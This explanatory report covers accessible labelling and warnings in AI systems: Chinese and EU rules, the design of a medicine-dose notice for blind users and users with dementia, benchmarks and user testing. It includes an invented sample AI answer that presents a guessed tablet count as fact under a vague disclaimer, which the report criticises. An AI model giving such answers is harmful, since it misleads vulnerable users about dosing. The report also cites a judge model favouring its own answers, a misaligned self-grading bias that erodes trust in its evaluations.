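China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. The Measures require hidden labels in a file's metadata and, for content that could confuse or mislead the public, labels that people can see or hear.

For audio, the label can be a spoken statement or a rhythm, placed at the start, end or another suitable point. The standard specifies the rhythm as short-long, short-short, which is "AI" in Morse code. Few listeners will recognize this, so the spoken statement is better for most people. A service can also put a prominent label in the interface around the player, but a screen reader may not announce the label.

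China's labeling Measures require an AI-generated video to carry a prominent label on its opening frame and around the player, but they don't require a spoken one, so someone who only hears the video may get no label. The Measures set no accessibility requirements for labels. China's 2023 law on barrier-free environments separately covers digital services. It places duties on publicly funded websites and apps but mostly just encourages private ones to be accessible.

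China has stronger rules for social media. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and platforms must check the metadata and add a visible label. If the metadata is missing, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-generated when the user has declared it, or as suspected AI-generated when the platform finds other signs of AI.

The EU exempts people from labelling deepfakes they post for purely personal, non-professional reasons. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this could cover a large share of social media users, so labels from platforms remain essential. But a platform that only hosts other people's content is not a deployer under Article 50, and the Commission can only encourage it to preserve the labels.

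Disabled people have particular reason to worry about unlabelled fakes. Noori describes fake accounts that pose as disability advocates and deepfakes that exploit people with Down syndrome, and warns that disabled people may be at greater risk of deception as AI content improves. If someone earns money from such an account, the personal exemption should not apply, but the authorities would still have to find them.

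### Complaints and fines

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50, and the Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Anyone who believes a company has broken the rules can complain, and an authority can also investigate without a complaint.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €1 million up to €30,000.

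No authority appears to have fined a company over an inaccessible AI notice. The duties on identity disclosures and deepfakes have applied for only four months. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, so that duty became fully enforceable only this week.

Complaints may be a poor way to find inaccessible notices because the people affected often don't know that they missed one. A blind user who never hears an AI label doesn't know there is a fault to report, and a man who believes his AI companion is a real woman has no reason to complain to a regulator. Someone else will often have to notice the fault. Noori advises disability organisations to collect accounts of AI systems that don't work and pass them to the authorities. Noori also wants the authorities to build close relations with the disability movement so that they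 understand disabled people's needs when investigating inaccessible systems.

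## Writing and testing a notice: an example

A woman photographs a box of tablets and asks an AI app how many to take. The pharmacist's label is readable except for one digit, which could be a 3 or an 8. The app might answer like this:

> "This appears to be a box of prednisolone 5 mg tablets. Prednisolone is a steroid that reduces inflammation. Doctors prescribe it for conditions such as asthma and arthritis. The label says to take 8 tablets once a day, in the morning, with food. Do not stop taking this medicine suddenly. AI can make mistakes, so always consult a healthcare professional."

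This answer is invented, but bad photos of medicines are common. Garg and colleagues cite an analysis of 265 photos that blind people took of medicine packages, of which only 46% were legible.

At 300 words a minute, a screen reader user hears the number after seven seconds and the disclaimer after ten, so someone who only wanted the number may stop listening before the disclaimer. The only hedge, "appears to be", applies to the medicine's name, which the app could read easily. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 kinds of failure in AI answers for blind people. This answer has at least three of them: it presents a guess as a fact, doesn't suggest a new photo, and includes background that delays what the user needs.

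With the packet of ham, the app could recommend the earlier date because wasting ham is harmless. With the tablets, neither number is a safe default. Eight might be far too many, but three might be dangerously few for someone whose body has adjusted to a higher dose. The notice therefore has to get the user to someone who can find out the right number.

The two rewrites below are illustrations. Nobody has tested them.

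### For a blind user with a screen reader

The user would hear:

- "Answer ready, with a warning."
- "Answer, heading level 3."
- "I can't read how many tablets to take. The number is blurred and could be 3 or 8. Ask your pharmacist before you take any."
- "The rest of the label is readable: prednisolone 5 milligrams, once a day, in the morning, with food."
- "Call Hill Street Pharmacy, button."
- "Take another photo, button."

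The third item contains the whole warning and takes five seconds. The table shows which step of warning processing each change fixes, using the model that Conzola and Wogalter describe.

| Change | Step it repairs | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| The warning is real text under a heading | Channel | Interface |
| An announcement mentions the warning | Attention | Interface |
| The doubtful number comes first, without the background on steroids | Attention | Model |
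| "I can't read how many tablets to take" replaces "AI can make mistakes" | Comprehension | Model |
| The user hears the reason for the doubt and both possible numbers | Beliefs | Model |
| A button calls the pharmacy | Motivation and behaviour | Interface |

Hearing both numbers lets her check them against what she already knows. If she has taken three tablets every morning for a year, an 8 would be surprising and worth mentioning to the pharmacist.

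Asking her "Is it 8?" would be riskier. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) describes a prototype that reads handwritten prescriptions and asks the user to confirm uncertain names. In one test, the author himself answered "Yes" to dantrolene, a muscle relaxant, when the line was for ketorolac, a painkiller. The paper warns that a suggested answer may anchor the user.

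A second photo may solve the problem, as further photos sometimes did for blind people using Be My AI in the study *Say It My Way* (2026). If it does, the app should begin its next answer with the result, such as "The number is readable now: 3 tablets", and mark the earlier warning as out of date so that she doesn't later find two conflicting answers.

Participants in that study mostly asked their questions without trying to control the form of the answer. The clearer version should therefore be the default, so she doesn't have to request it.

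### For a user with mild dementia

The second user can see well and reads short sentences easily, but he may forget a message within minutes. His version has two sentences and two buttons:

- "Call Hill Street Pharmacy before you take these tablets."
- "Ask them how many to take."
- Buttons: "Call the pharmacy" and "Why?"

Naming a particular pharmacy improves comprehension because he doesn't have to work out who counts as a "healthcare professional". Leaving out both numbers helps him remember the notice correctly, since if he heard "3 or 8", he might remember only the 8. The "Why?" button addresses his beliefs by explaining that the photo is blurred, and the call button makes it easier to act.

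The model can't control how long those two sentences stay on the screen, so the interface should keep them there until he has called or deliberately closed the message. It should show them again if he opens a reminder for the same tablets. The app should take the pharmacy's number from his saved contacts, because it could also misread a phone number in a blurred photo. When the pharmacy is closed, the button should call a health advice line, since putting off a dose until Monday could also harm him.

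A better solution would not rely on the photo. *AI-Care* (Yadav, 2026) describes a voice assistant for people with Alzheimer's disease that answers questions about medicines from records a caregiver has verified, and splits long answers into chunks before speaking them. With a verified record, the app could give this man the number straight away. But doctors often reduce prednisolone in steps, so last month's record may be wrong today. If the record and a readable label disagree, the app should send him to the pharmacist rather than choose between them.

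### Where to build in the caution

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues describe three points at which developers can influence an answer: when they train the model, when an app developer writes the model's standing instructions, and when users choose their settings. They propose nine behaviours for AI that assists blind people. Three apply directly to the blurred label: stating uncertainty, explaining how to take a better photo, and referring the user to someone who can help. The list draws on their diary study and earlier research, but they have not tested whether a model that follows it causes fewer mistakes. Comparable guidance from the large AI developers is hard to find.

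Training can reward some of these qualities. *PAVE* (2026) trains a model to answer blind people's questions about video, using four criteria: safety and actionability, no made-up content, sufficient detail, and conciseness. The criteria can conflict. For example, the shortest answer to the woman's question is "8", which may not give her enough detail.

Some protections should not depend on the model's wording. The prescription prototype withholds its "Good to go" message whenever a line is unreadable, and an app could block any dose that contains an unreadable digit. These checks catch only the errors the software flags as doubtful. The prototype confidently accepted wrong readings of two of the 89 lines the researchers could score, including a syrup called Napa that it misread as morphine.

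The caution also has to come early enough in the app's processing. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) traced errors through an app that runs entirely on a phone. On handwritten prescriptions, 43 of 45 medicines never reached the language model in readable form, so no instruction to the model could have produced a useful caveat about them. A redesigned version found 67% of all the medicines, typed and handwritten, up from 8%, with no unsafe output. But it took 61 seconds per photo instead of about 12, so a blind user needs to hear that the app is still working during that time.

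Only the interface can make sure new text reaches a screen reader without moving the user away from what they are reading. The chat interface in *Touching or Chatting* managed focus and scrolling so that people kept their place when a message arrived.

*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) suggests letting people turn off repeated warnings about a condition they name, with the option to turn them back on. The idea came from one participant, and the paper calls it tentative. A woman who has taken steroids for ten years could turn off the reminder not to stop taking them suddenly. The warning about the blurred number should stay, because her experience doesn't help the app read the number.

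### What automated checkers can find

The original answer would probably pass an automated accessibility check, because it is plain text in ordinary paragraphs and a checker can't detect that the 8 is a guess. Checkers are good at finding a call button without a name or grey text with too little contrast, but they can't determine whether the warning comes early enough or whether a person would understand it.

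Estimates of how much automated tests find depend on what is counted. Deque, which sells testing tools, reports that automated tests found 57.38% of all accessibility issues in its audits. The usual industry estimate of 20–30% is instead the share of WCAG criteria that software can test, and a few easily tested criteria can account for many issues. *What Does X% of Issues Mean?* (2022) points out that Deque's figure falls to roughly 30% without one criterion about code errors, which W3C has since dropped. It adds that the match with the usual estimate may be a coincidence. None of these percentages covers the meaning of an AI answer.

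Streaming is another gap. The blog tianpan.co (2026) notes that checkers cannot evaluate a streaming answer because no standard defines what accessible streaming is.

AI can extend these checks. *ScreenAudit* (2025) simulates how someone moves through a mobile app with a screen reader, then uses a language model to check the result for errors. It found 69.2% of the known errors, and about 72% of the errors it reported were real. It can help find faults, but a clean report would not show that the notice works.

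*Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) presents a tool that answers questions about scientific documents and supports keyboard and screen reader use. The paper states that nobody has evaluated how usable the tool is for blind readers, and that model scores, software tests and good intentions cannot establish this.

### What the benchmarks measure

VIABLE, a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases for comparing AI models), comes closest to testing the answer about the tablets. Zhao and colleagues took good answers to questions about videos, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 insert known failures, and asked seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to identify them. To verify the labels, two of the researchers checked 200 cases and found the intended failure in 94.8%.

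In cases with a single failure, the best judge, GPT-5.4, identified it 52.6% of the time, even though it could give two answers. The leading models had particular trouble with missing evidence and with answers that should have asked for a new photo, both central problems in the prednisolone example. GPT-5.4 also preferred its own answer to the reference answer in 94.2% of comparisons. Newer models may be better judges, but a company should not let a model grade its own warnings without human checks.

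Zhao and colleagues then gave the judges extra tools for examining the video, which improved their diagnoses by an average of 4.6 percentage points. In a pilot, two blind or low-vision people preferred answers revised with the improved feedback in 67.5% of 40 comparisons. They rated clarity and helpfulness but did not verify what was in the videos.

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested more broadly for harm to disabled people. Two people with relevant expertise judged each of 525 answers from three models. Questions with no hostile intent produced harmful answers 13.9% of the time. One answer told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. The benchmark includes 12 prompts for "digital strain", which covers very long or inconsistently formatted answers. The two judges disagreed on 27.2% of the answers, so a single reviewer's approval of a notice is weak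 evidence.

Other benchmarks on disability and accessibility measure different things. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) compared answers to 234 neutral questions with answers to 2,106 versions that mentioned a disability. Answers to the versions that mentioned a disability tended to have a more negative tone, more stereotypes and more factual errors. *Who Gets Left Behind?* (2025) audits models' knowledge of accessibility, and *AIMAC* checks web pages that models build. A model could do well on all three and still mention the blurred digit in the middle of a paragraph.

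Even less work covers cognitive impairment. The review *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* found that research seldom addresses reading level or comprehensibility. Automatic scores are a poor substitute for readers here too. In *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025), scores that compared texts with professional rewrites generally did not correlate well with experts' judgements. None of these benchmarks tests whether a person with dementia can use a chatbot's answer.

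### Four things to measure with people

A test of the tablet notice should use an empty box with an invented medicine name, and participants should use their own phones and settings. Some photos should have a blurred digit and others should be clear. The researcher should introduce the session as a trial of the app, because people who expect a warning will listen for one.

| Question | How to find out | Weaker substitute |
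|---|---|---|
| Did they notice the notice? | Record what the screen reader speaks, then ask what the app told them | Checking that the notice was on the page |
| Did they understand it? | Ask them to explain it in their own words | Asking "Was that clear?" |
| Did they act on it? | Watch whether they call a mock pharmacy, take a new photo or count out tokens as tablets | Asking what they would do |
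| Do they still rely on correct answers? | Count unnecessary calls and retakes when the photo is clear | Asking how much they trust the app |

Measuring separately whether people notice, understand and act on a warning shows what to fix. Suppose 12 of 20 people notice it, 11 of those understand it and eight act on it. Plainer wording could help only the one person who noticed the warning but didn't understand it. The eight people who never noticed it need a change to the interface.

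The last row shows whether the warning also frightens people who get a clear answer. The rewrite might raise the number of people who check a blurred dose from 5 to 18 out of 20, but lower the number who use a clear answer without an unnecessary call from 19 to 10. A test with only blurred photos would then look like a success, even though half the users were phoning the pharmacy about a label that the app had read correctly.

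Each person should see only one version of the notice, or half should see the old version first and half should see the new one first. Otherwise practice could make whichever version people see second look better.

Users can give higher satisfaction scores to the more dangerous design. In Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' diary study, satisfaction averaged 4.13 out of 5 even though the app made frequent errors on follow-up questions. Many errors go unnoticed, as in an experiment cited by Garg and colleagues where blind participants detected only half of an object recogniser's mistakes.

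Satisfaction ratings can't show whether a warning protected people. A woman may give five stars to the quick, complete answer "8 tablets", but only three if she hears that the number is unreadable and has to phone someone. Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because people may turn off a warning that annoys them.

### Including people with cognitive impairments

People with dementia need to test the version written for them. Spain's Easy Read standard similarly requires people with intellectual disabilities to validate texts, according to *Prompt-Based Simplification for Plain Language using Spanish Language Models*.

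Meng and colleagues show how to adapt an interview. They obtained written consent from every participant, and also from caregivers when a participant had limited cognitive capacity. They used simple language, asked questions one step at a time, repeated and confirmed what people meant, and did not press anyone who couldn't answer. Where possible, they interviewed caregivers after the participants, and they treated disagreements between the two accounts as findings.

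A test of a notice needs some further precautions:

- Ask for consent again at each session, and have the person explain in their own words what they are agreeing to. Turning away or becoming upset should count as a wish to stop, even if a relative has signed the form.
- Say that the app is being tested and the person is not, so that they feel free to admit confusion.
- Let a supporter attend, but address the participant first. Record who read the message, who decided and who pressed the button.
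- Ask about the notice again after 15 minutes, since a correct answer straight away says little about memory.
- Never use the person's own medicine. Someone with memory loss might go home remembering "8 tablets" and forget that it was a test.

Stopping at a warning does not prove that someone understood it. A lack of complaints is also poor evidence, because people can complain less as their impairment worsens. If people with severe impairment can't take part directly, testers should record their understanding as unknown rather than infer it from a caregiver's account.

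### What 20 participants can show

Suppose 20 people try the new notice and nobody misses it. The true miss rate could still be well above zero. If each user has a probability *p* of missing the notice, the chance that none of the 20 does so is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting this chance at 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139, or about 14%.

Even if one user in seven missed the notice, about one such study in 20 would get a perfect result. The one-in-seven limit falls slowly as the sample grows.

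| Participants, none of whom misses the notice | Upper limit for the true miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of the 20 people misses the notice, the limit rises to about 22%. If the study has ten blind people and ten people with dementia, the 14% figure doesn't apply to either group alone, because the limit for a group of ten is 26% even when nobody in it misses the notice. Showing the notice to the same 20 people five times isn't equivalent to testing 100 people, since someone who misses it once is likely to miss it again.

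The calculation also assumes that participants resemble the eventual users. Twenty experienced screen reader users recruited through a technology mailing list could all notice a warning that most beginners would miss.

Small studies are much better at finding faults than at showing that a notice prevents overdoses. If a fault affects 30% of users, the chance that at least one of five participants will encounter it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A developer can therefore test with five people, fix what goes wrong and test again with five others. The developer needs a much larger study before relying on the notice to prevent overdoses. Even if that study goes well, the developer should keep the rule that blocks an unreadable dose.
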